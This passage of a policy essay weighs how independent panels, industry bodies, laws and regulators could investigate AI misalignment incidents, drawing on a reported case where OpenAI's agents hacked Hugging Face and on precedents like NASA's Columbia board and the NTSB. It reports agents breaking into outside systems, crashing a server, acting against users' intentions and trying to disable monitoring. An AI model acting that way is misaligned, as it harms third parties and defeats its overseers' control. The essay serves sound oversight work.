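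A rule that copies logs automatically would preserve them even if the investigators arrived two weeks later, while a panel without such a rule might still lose them. The decay of evidence is therefore a better reason to set the rules on records early than to choose the members early. Interviews are the exception, because someone has to conduct them before the witnesses forget details or settle on a common story. The company's lawyers are a poor choice for this, since their duty is to protect the company.

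### What to fix early and what to leave open

Most parts of a panel can be split into a rule that the company sets in advance and a decision that somebody makes once the facts are known. In both arguments, however, the company creates the whole panel at once.

| Part | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A roster of candidates, and a method of drawing from it | The people who will hear the case |
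| Conflict checks | The questions, and who judges the answers | The checks themselves |
| Specialist skills | The chair's power to add members and hire staff | Which specialists the case needs |
| Trigger | A list of events, and who may declare one | Whether the event is on the list |
| Records | What the developer must copy, and how quickly | Anything unusual about this incident |
| Access | The right to see logs, run models and interview staff | The particular systems and people |
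| Money | A fund that the developer cannot take back | More money if the review grows |
| Publication | The categories of secret that the developer may redact, and who settles disputes | Each redaction |
| Scope | A minimum list of questions | Everything else |

Scope is the part that most clearly has to wait until after the incident, because nobody can write good questions about an unknown failure. But a developer that leaves the scope entirely open can later exclude whatever looks worst. A minimum list of questions, set in advance, would prevent that. It could require the panel to establish what happened, who in the company knew of it and when, and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI's mandate for METR covered only what happened.

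The rule on records should also cover the model that misbehaved, because investigators may want to run it. METR could not do this at OpenAI, which had an obvious security reason for shutting the model down. A rule written in advance could have required OpenAI to keep a copy that investigators could run on isolated computers.

Conflict checks have to wait for the incident, but whoever will rule on conflicts should be chosen beforehand. If the developer made those rulings, it could easily remove strict reviewers, since almost everyone competent has some tie to the industry. The panel's chair, or someone outside both the company and the panel, could make them instead and publish the reasons.

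### How large a roster has to be

A hypothetical example shows how much a roster helps. Suppose that each expert has a 40 per cent chance of a disqualifying tie to a given incident, independently of the others, and that a review needs at least four members without conflicts.

If a developer names exactly five people, at least four of them must be clear for the panel to work. The chance that exactly four are clear is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 26 per cent, and the chance that all five are clear is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, so the panel has about a 34 per cent chance of being able to work. With a roster of fifteen, nine will be clear on average, and the chance that at least four are clear is 99.8 per cent.

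The assumption of independence is doubtful in AI, where the evaluators know each other and some share offices and donors. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that one shared tie disqualifies everybody on the list, every figure falls to 70 per cent of what it was.

| Candidates named in advance | Chance of four clear members, independent ties | Same, with a 30% chance of a shared tie |
|---|---|---|
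| Five | 34% | 24% |
| Ten | 95% | 66% |
| Fifteen | 99.8% | 70% |
| Fifteen, of whom six come from other fields | 99.8% | 86% |

Extra names on the roster quickly solve the problem of individual ties, and most of the benefit comes from the first ten, but they do little about a tie that members share. With a roster drawn from one small community, the figure could not rise above 70 per cent, however long the list.

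The last row assumes that six of the fifteen come from fields such as aviation safety or financial auditing, and that the shared tie does not affect them. If the tie rules out all nine AI specialists, there is still a 54 per cent chance that at least four of the six are free of conflicts. These members would know less about AI, so they would have to hire technical staff, some of whom might have the same tie as the specialists. Staff with that conflict can still do useful work, provided they do not write the conclusions.

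A long roster lets whoever picks the panel look for the most lenient combination of members. If nine people are clear of conflicts, there are 126 possible panels of four. A company that picked the panel itself after an incident would regain much of the freedom that early appointment was meant to remove. It could avoid this by drawing names at random or in an order set beforehand, and by allowing the chair to add a specialist but not to pass over anyone who was clear.

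### Who declares that an incident has happened

The developer is the natural party to call in a panel that is already in place because it usually has the records. But it also has the most to lose, and it may not know that anything is wrong. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the first bad behaviour before OpenAI discovered that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. According to Krishnan, Painter told senators that agents work so fast and do so much that people often cannot supervise them in detail.

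Ten members of the House of Representatives objected to relying on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", in a September letter quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies do not have to report such events.

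A developer has less room to stay silent if the trigger is a specific event. Managers can argue at length about whether an incident was "serious", but it is much harder to argue about whether a model entered another organisation's computers without permission. However, a precise list of triggers will miss kinds of failure that its writers did not foresee, and it does not help with incidents that the developer has not noticed.

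The panel could declare its own trigger if its members had regular access to the developer's incident log. This would remove the developer's veto, but the panel would have to do some work between incidents, like a standing body, and somebody would have to pay for it. There may also be a lot to read. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, though only four companies had contributed their internal models and information.

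A panel could not spend months on every such case, but it could open a short inquiry whenever two members asked for one, and a full investigation only if a majority agreed after seeing the results. Members paid per case would have a reason to open too many, so a fixed retainer would be better. Members who had grown close to the company might open too few, but if the panel had to publish a reason each time it declined to investigate, outsiders could at least notice a pattern.

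A third party, such as the victim of an attack or a government agency, has no reason to protect the developer. Hugging Face knew it was under attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible. But outsiders see only the incidents that reach them. When OpenAI's agents crashed one of the company's servers on 4 July, nobody outside the company could have complained. Third parties also have their own motives, and a competitor might demand a review just to cause trouble.

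Under present arrangements, a third party can only ask for an investigation. On 30 July, ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, published its *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), which called for a thorough investigation of the attack with the support of independent auditors. The letter suggested that the results could inform further government action, but the signatories had no power to begin an investigation.

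A panel should have all three kinds of trigger because their weaknesses differ. The developer would have to report any event on the list, the panel could open a case from the log, and a victim could petition the panel directly. A mistaken trigger would lead to a short inquiry, which is a small burden compared with the harm of missing an incident.

### The Columbia Accident Investigation Board

NASA already had plans for an investigation board when it lost the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts on 1 February 2003. It lost contact with the shuttle just before 9 a.m. By 10:30 its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had activated the board, which NASA had planned after the Challenger accident of 1986, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The board held its first official meeting the next evening and began investigating the following morning.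 By comparison, METR and Redwood started work 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

NASA's plan dealt with the problem of unknown ties by naming posts instead of people. Seven seats went to whoever held certain government jobs, such as the Air Force's chief of safety, the commander of the Naval Safety Center and the head of accident investigation at the Federal Aviation Administration. Six of these jobs were outside NASA, so NASA had no say in who would hold them when an accident happened.

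The seventh seat was reserved for a senior NASA official with no connection to the mission. This conflict-of-interest rule was written in advance and applied after the accident. The seat was vacant when the accident happened, and O'Keefe gave it to G. Scott Hubbard, the director of a NASA research centre. He chose Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, as chair.

NASA's plan also covered evidence, so preserving it did not have to wait for the board's first meeting. SpaceRef's *Hearing Charter*, a background paper for a congressional hearing, records that NASA immediately activated a contingency plan to preserve all information about the flight and set up a team to find and store the debris.

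The board was quick but much less independent. In their first week, its members decided that the charter NASA had written beforehand contained inconsistencies and did too little to secure their independence. VOA's *NASA Panel Becoming More Independent* (2003) reported that Democrats in Congress also doubted the independence of a board appointed by the head of NASA.

Sixteen members of the House Science Committee asked President Bush for a new charter modeled on that of the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan created after the Challenger accident. They therefore considered an ad hoc body more independent than the one NASA had prepared in advance. NASA changed the charter the same day, but Representative Gordon wrote to the president on 7 February that the changes did not go far enough, according to SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* (2003).

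*NASA adjusts independent panel after Congressional criticism* (2003) reports that the following week O'Keefe removed the deadline for the board's work and every reference to NASA overseeing or reviewing it. Representative Sherwood Boehlert still told a hearing that the charter's words did not guarantee independence. SpaceNews reports that further changes, made on the advice of congressional leaders, freed Gehman from having to coordinate with NASA or wait for its approval on any part of the investigation.

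O'Keefe signed the final charter on 18 February. It gave the board its own staff and records, and gave Gehman control of a separate budget and the power to appoint new members. Any member who disagreed with the conclusions could publish a minority report. The board also had final authority over the NASA employees who helped it, according to Fox News.

Gehman used these powers. Between 6 February and 5 March the board added five members with skills it lacked, including the physicist Douglas Osheroff and the former astronaut Sally Ride, which brought it to 13. On 25 February he asked O'Keefe to reassign the senior shuttle managers involved in the flight. The scope also grew, because congressional committees asked the board to examine the whole shuttle programme since its beginning. These changes fit the division between what a company can fix early and what it has to leave open.

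The board also promised its witnesses confidentiality. Only board members and a few authorised staff could read the witnesses' statements, and the board left questions of personal blame to NASA and Congress. An employee who feared dismissal could therefore speak more freely than an OpenAI employee can under the agreement with Apollo. Because of this promise, the board had to leave some of what it learned out of its public report.

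The Columbia case shows that an organization can constitute a panel before an incident. It is weaker support for the claim that early terms are better, because NASA wrote the worse charter before the accident and accepted the better one in the 17 days after it. NASA accepted the changes because members of Congress, whose support it needed, demanded them, and because the panel already had a chair who could say what was wrong with the old wording.

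An AI developer may face no comparable pressure, so it would do better to start from the charter Gehman ended with. The panel should be free to ask for more than that charter provides, and the company should be barred from offering less. NASA's trigger for convening the board would be harder to copy, because millions of people knew within hours that the shuttle was gone and NASA could not decide that nothing serious had happened.

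### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States government has also tried appointing a board before the incidents it would review. President Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 on the model of the country's transport accident investigator, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Safety Review Board*. Its task was to review significant cyber incidents and recommend improvements to government and industry. Its members were officials and private experts, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*. Because they served from one case to the next, the board was closer to a standing body than NASA's panel was.

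The private members were volunteers from the industry that the board reviewed. One of them, according to Dark Reading, was Chris Krebs of the security company SentinelOne, who had previously run CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. People like Krebs understand attacks because they deal with them at work, but their employers compete with some of the companies under review. SentinelOne, for example, competes with Microsoft in security software, so one of its executives would have good reason to recuse himself from a case about Microsoft.

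Recusal works well enough when a case concerns one company and most members have no tie to it, but it becomes harder as more companies are involved. In January 2025 the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that had entered the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies. A member could have a conflict through a tie to any of those companies or to their equipment suppliers.

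The board did not finish that investigation. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes his memo, which gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". The dismissals also covered the department's AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

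The board had recently published a scathing report on Microsoft (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2025). There is no sign that the report or the Salt Typhoon inquiry caused the dismissals. They affected every committee, and the department told former members they could reapply. The dismissals had the same effect on the inquiry whatever the motive.

A former member of two of the department's other committees argued in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the purge was certain to produce committees that would tell the administration what it wanted to hear. The article also describes the purge as contrary to how the department had run such committees. The prediction may be too confident, but the mechanism is plausible, since anyone who reapplied would know why a member might lose the job. Senator Mark Warner and other lawmakers later urged the department to re-establish the board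 (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*).

Choosing members early is supposed to stop the appointing party from selecting them to suit the incident. That protection disappears if the appointing party can dismiss them once it knows what the incident is. An AI developer with this power could wait to see how an investigation was going, then replace the panel with an ad hoc body of its choice. To prevent this, the charter could keep members in office until they had reported on any case already open. The company could still decline to renew them afterwards.

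### The panel to verify artificial general intelligence

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on an independent expert panel that would meet only if OpenAI declared that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). The companies' partnership gave Microsoft certain exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved AGI. According to TechRadar, OpenAI could previously make that declaration alone.

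The declaration would have been worth a lot of money. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, for example, were to last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft to deny it. This conflict could have helped keep the panel impartial, because each company would have objected to experts who favoured the other. A developer that appoints its own incident panel has no opposing party to object to its choice of experts.

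The announcement did not explain who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. The companies could have settled both later, but by then each would have known which experts and which test would suit it.

An incident panel needs more than the power to verify what a company declares. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the risk was a false declaration, and a panel that checks declarations is a good defence against that. But a developer that has had an accident stands to lose from declaring it and may stay silent, in which case a panel that can only verify declarations would never learn of the accident.

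The clause lasted about six months. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, has traced its history through the companies' statements. On 27 February 2026 they said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but on 27 April they announced a new agreement without the condition. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

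The two companies were entitled to drop the panel, since it existed to settle a commercial question between them and they had found another way to do so. But an incident panel protects people who are not parties to the contract. If only the developer and the panel's members have signed its charter, they can agree to end it without the public having a say. OpenAI's promise to keep its safety committee's power to halt releases is harder to undo, because the attorneys general of two states would have to consent. A developer could give an incident panel the same protection by making its charter part of an agreement with a regulator.

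### METR's proposal of July 2026

METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* is the most detailed plan so far for investigating incidents at AI developers. METR published it on 28 July 2026, one day before agreeing terms with OpenAI. METR says it outlines the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

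The Decoder sets out a fuller investigation, which should first establish what the misbehaviour was. Besides the questions that were included in METR's mandate at OpenAI, investigators should ask what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause or only this instance.

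Investigators need much more than transcripts to answer these questions. METR wants them to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether a model trained without it still misbehaves.

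Most of this list could go into a charter before any incident. The questions are general enough to suit many failures, and a developer could promise today to preserve the models and training data needed to answer them. Without such a promise, METR's investigation at OpenAI barely addressed the second half of the plan, on causes and fixes.

The plan describes how to investigate but does not bind any company to allow an investigation. It also leaves open whether independent researchers lead the work or only review it. Researchers who lead choose which evidence to look for, while those who review mostly see what the company has already found. A developer that prefers to give researchers the weaker, reviewing role can do so for each incident, unless it has committed itself beforehand.

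The choice of investigators is also undecided, and METR is not a neutral adviser on it because it is one of the few organisations that can do the work. If the roster included METR and several others, the chair could leave METR out when it had a conflict of interest, for example after an incident at Anthropic that METR's embedded team might have been expected to notice.

The length and cost of an investigation cannot be settled until an incident occurs. A search through the transcripts of one test might take days, while an ablation test could require retraining a large model. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first inquiries so that the public can learn the basic facts sooner. OpenAI initially offered two days. A charter could still set a minimum of, say, four weeks and let the panel extend it without the company's consent by giving written reasons.

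## Review bodies created by law or by several developers together

A developer can usually rewrite the charter of its own incident panel. If a law creates the review, the developer has to persuade a legislature to change the law. If several developers create the review together, one of them can leave but can't end it for the others. By December 2026 the United States had a voluntary accord, plans for an industry body and a few state laws, but no agency whose job was to investigate AI incidents.

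### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now uses for AI. The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers it asks for:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
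- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The external auditor and the board committee would both be review bodies, but the company has a lot of influence over each. Business Standard notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the system that produced many false reports. Anthropic could probably count Accenture as its auditor even though the two companies do other business together.

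The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to hire the auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance by that date too.

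It would make more sense for the committee to meet first. At a company without such a committee, managers will probably choose the auditor, because the committee may not meet for another month. The auditor may also start work before the company has settled the standards its controls should meet. If the committee met earlier, it could choose the auditor and agree on what to examine, so the auditor would not owe the job to the managers whose work it assessed.

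Nobody can enforce the accord directly. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Officials from the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, follow up on the accord. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the force's task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. Officials with that task may be slow to press a company for a fix that would delay its next model.

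The promises could still gain some legal force. A company that announces an independent auditor but gives the auditor nothing to examine might face a claim that it misled the public. California already makes a similar claim against OpenAI over earlier safety promises. The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

The accord creates recurring review, but an incident doesn't trigger any of its four layers. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the company would still decide whether anyone outside it investigated. The auditor would know the company's controls and could start quickly, but it might have told the committee a month earlier that those controls worked.

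### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic to create a joint body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

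The companies are modelling the new authority on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had publicly suggested this approach in July. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) that the authority would also turn developers' voluntary promises into specific standards, and that the working group was discussing whether the authority should test models itself.

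FINRA has powers that the AI authority would lack. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put it out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. According to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, the AI authority's standards would be voluntary and its membership was still under discussion. Stan writes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

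A voluntary authority could still be useful. A member that left in the middle of an inquiry would have to explain why, and customers or insurers could insist on membership. The authority could also run the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed. The companies have not announced how they would pay for the authority. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA through fees, and AI developers would presumably do something similar. If three founders each supplied a third of the budget, the authority would find it hard to ignore a threat by one of them to leave.

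The three companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a general partner at the venture capital firm a16z before serving as a senior White House adviser on AI from January 2025 to June 2026, so he would understand both the industry and the government. But a16z invests in AI companies, so he would have to sell any interest he still had in its funds or let someone else make decisions that affected those companies.

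Smaller developers have a different reason to worry about the authority's impartiality. The founders would gain from standards that they already meet and that a new competitor can't afford. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. A common form for reporting incidents should be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because it restricts competition much less.

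The authority's most useful contribution to incident review would be its reporting rules, which could require members to report particular events. But the reported plans give the authority no role in investigating those events. Unless it gains one, it will be a standards body that helps others start reviews.

### State and European law

National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants* reported in November 2026 that Congress had not imposed comprehensive rules on AI, although the Democrats, who had just won control of it, wanted more regulation. Some states and the European Union have gone further.

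Illinois SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. An annual audit gives outsiders a regular reason to examine a company, but it may come long after an incident. If a model attacked another company in February, the auditor might not look at the attack until the following winter, after some of the evidence had disappeared. If developers choose their own auditors, those auditors will also have an incentive to keep the developer satisfied so that their contract is renewed each year.

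As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have set up voluntary, recurring reviews for AI developers. The state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, after considering how independent each organisation was from the AI industry. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general would therefore have to watch the certifiers closely and withdraw the designation of any that became too lenient.

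AB 1405, another California proposal from 2025, would set up a state register of AI auditors, let the public report their misconduct, and impose rules meant to protect their independence. It would not create recurring review or review after an incident. Its rules would be valuable alongside a law that requires audits, but do little without one. A legislature could use the same register to list people qualified to investigate incidents.

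New York's RAISE Act also creates neither a standing nor an ad hoc review body. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The developer writes the report, so the law does not provide an independent account of what happened. The report gives the state an early warning, which could trigger a panel review if the state had a panel.

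Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. After a serious incident, they must report to the EU's AI Office within days and investigate the causes. Developers choose the evaluators but conduct the incident investigation themselves, so the code requires independent review more clearly before a release than after an incident.

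The AI Act gives the European Commission the stronger power to evaluate a model itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, including members of a standing scientific panel, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can also alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk. Europe therefore has something close to a roster of reviewers chosen before an incident, and developers do not control when a review starts.

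This power might not cover an accident during testing, because the Act generally exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI model during an evaluation. The rest ran on a released model, which the Commission might have had a clearer basis for examining.

### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

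The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. It combines a standing body with teams formed for individual accidents. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The board has a permanent staff of about 400.

After a major crash, the board sends a team to the site, usually within hours. The team has an investigator in charge and specialists in subjects such as engines, air traffic control and human performance. The board has already hired and trained these people. It can choose those with the right skills once it knows roughly what happened, and the airline cannot pick investigators who suit its own interests.

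The investigators can inspect records, take custody of wreckage and issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce documents or testify) without the airline's permission. Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena on the two most relevant provisions, which require aircraft operators to preserve wreckage and records and allow the board to confer with employees and hire outside experts. A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to preserve its agents' message board as soon as it knew of the attack, before any agreement with METR.

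The board still needs help from the companies, because the people who built an aircraft know it best. Under its party system, it can invite the manufacturer, the airline, a pilots' union and others to supply technical staff, who join working groups led by an NTSB investigator. They help collect and interpret facts, but the board keeps them out of the final analysis of the cause. Each party can submit its own proposed findings. The board excludes lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages.

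A manufacturer that expects lawsuits has a conflict of interest in this arrangement, since its engineers may steer a working group away from a design fault. The board limits this risk by having its own investigator lead each group. The parties also often have opposing interests, so a pilots' union will object if the manufacturer blames the crew too readily. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and Hugging Face could both have been parties, and each would have had a reason to question the other's account. This check is weaker when the parties share an interest, for example in blaming a contractor who isn't taking part.

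The board can also remove a party without losing access to the evidence. In 2018 it expelled Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published information about the crash without the board's approval. Tesla said it had already withdrawn. The investigation continued, and the board could still compel Tesla to provide what it needed, a power METR would not have had at OpenAI.

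The board looks for causes and does not assign legal blame. American law bars people from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives companies and witnesses one less reason to withhold information. The board cannot order a company to adopt its recommendations. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could freely criticise the department's work, including its approval and supervision of aircraft. An AI investigator would similarly need to be separate from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which might have tested the model involved in an incident.

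### The case for a federal AI investigator

Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal investigator for AI in September 2026. It would have its own staff and money, examine the systems involved in an incident, and work with outside experts such as METR. It would open an investigation only on a clear trigger and limit it to the incident. These limits should reassure developers that one accident will not lead to a search of the whole company.

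The agency, not the developer, would have to decide where an incident begins and ends. The dates OpenAI chose kept METR from studying much of what OpenAI's agents did before and after the attack on Hugging Face, although all of it arguably belonged to one incident. The agency would also have to be selective about which incidents it investigates. According to an Axios report cited by Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. No agency could send a team to each, so it would probably have to focus on attacks on outsiders, serious harm and attempts to disable monitoring.

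The government might not find enough experts. Developers and well-funded nonprofits pay far more than most federal jobs, and an investigator hired today might not understand the systems of two years from now. The party system would partly solve this by requiring developers to lend the agency people who know the systems, and contracts with METR and others would also help. But the agency would need enough technical staff to tell when a company's engineer was misleading it, and METR's own ties would matter as much in a government investigation as in a private one.

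How much to keep secret is harder to settle. Developers fear that an investigation would expose their training methods or give attackers useful details. Arnold and Llerena propose that the law protect some confidential information. Transport law already does this in places. For example, it bars the board from releasing cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI agency could likewise publish what an agent did and summarise its reasoning without releasing the full record. The government might also want secrecy, especially if an incident revealed a new way of attacking computer networks. The law should therefore require a public version of every report and let somebody outside the agency review what the agency removes.

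A new agency might duplicate other inquiries. METR, a Senate subcommittee, several attorneys general and private plaintiffs have sought information about the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena would limit investigations to one agency and give it priority over the others. That would spare engineers from explaining the same logs to several teams, but it should not stop a state from enforcing its own laws. Some duplication is useful because a second inquiry can find what the first missed, particularly if the first relied on records the company selected.

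Political control is the most serious objection, because a government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly may not want the agency to find that a leading company was reckless. It could leave posts vacant, cut the agency's budget or appoint members who think AI risks are exaggerated. Long terms and seats for both parties offer some protection, but a president may challenge them. In May 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chair, before his term ended, and the administration had already stopped a Cyber Safety Review Board inquiry by dismissing the board.

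A permanent staff makes a review body less likely to collapse completely. When the Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members, it lost the people who were weighing the evidence, whereas NTSB investigators can keep working after a board member leaves. Congress could also strengthen an AI agency by requiring it to finish and publish any investigation it opened. Politicians could still put pressure on the agency, but this would at least differ from the pressure on a reviewer the developer invited. A developer's own panel could continue alongside the agency, so that neither the government nor the company controlled the only account of an incident.

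### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Some officials can already compel a developer to produce evidence, but they do so to find out whether it broke the law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state is suing on the grounds that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

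Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack.

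The suit does address a question that OpenAI kept out of METR's mandate. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. To prove this, Bonta's lawyers will need to show what managers knew and when, and they may be able to question those managers under oath. A judge would hear both sides, which offers some protection against bias. But if the parties settle before trial, much of the evidence might never become public.

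California says its subpoenas to OpenAI have not yet produced much evidence. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta, and no court has decided who is right. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to hand over as little as the law allows. It may answer an investigator more fully if nobody can use the investigator's report in a suit for damages, though it would still worry about its reputation.

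Bonta also has a mild conflict of interest, because in 2025 his office agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for promises about safety. His current suit suggests that the agreement has not made him lenient, but he may be more willing to blame the company for breaking its promises than to conclude that he should have demanded stronger ones.

Alabama's inquiry shows another difference between enforcement and neutral review. In the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Steve Marshall announced an investigation into OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". An enforcement official may reasonably start with an accusation and look for proof, but an impartial reviewer would first ask whether the safeguards were inadequate.

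Marshall's subpoena demanded the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. These employees could be the most useful witnesses to what managers knew before the attack. But if staff learn that a written warning may put their names in a legal file, some will raise concerns in conversation or keep quiet. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia avoided this problem by promising witnesses confidentiality. Confidentiality is hard to promise in an enforcement case, because the company has a right to challenge the evidence against it.

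The FTC has opened a wider probe of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It too can demand documents and testimony, but its job is to enforce consumer protection and competition law. It could win a case over misleading safety claims without finding out why a model attacked anyone, and it could close its inquiry after a dangerous incident if it found no violation of those laws.
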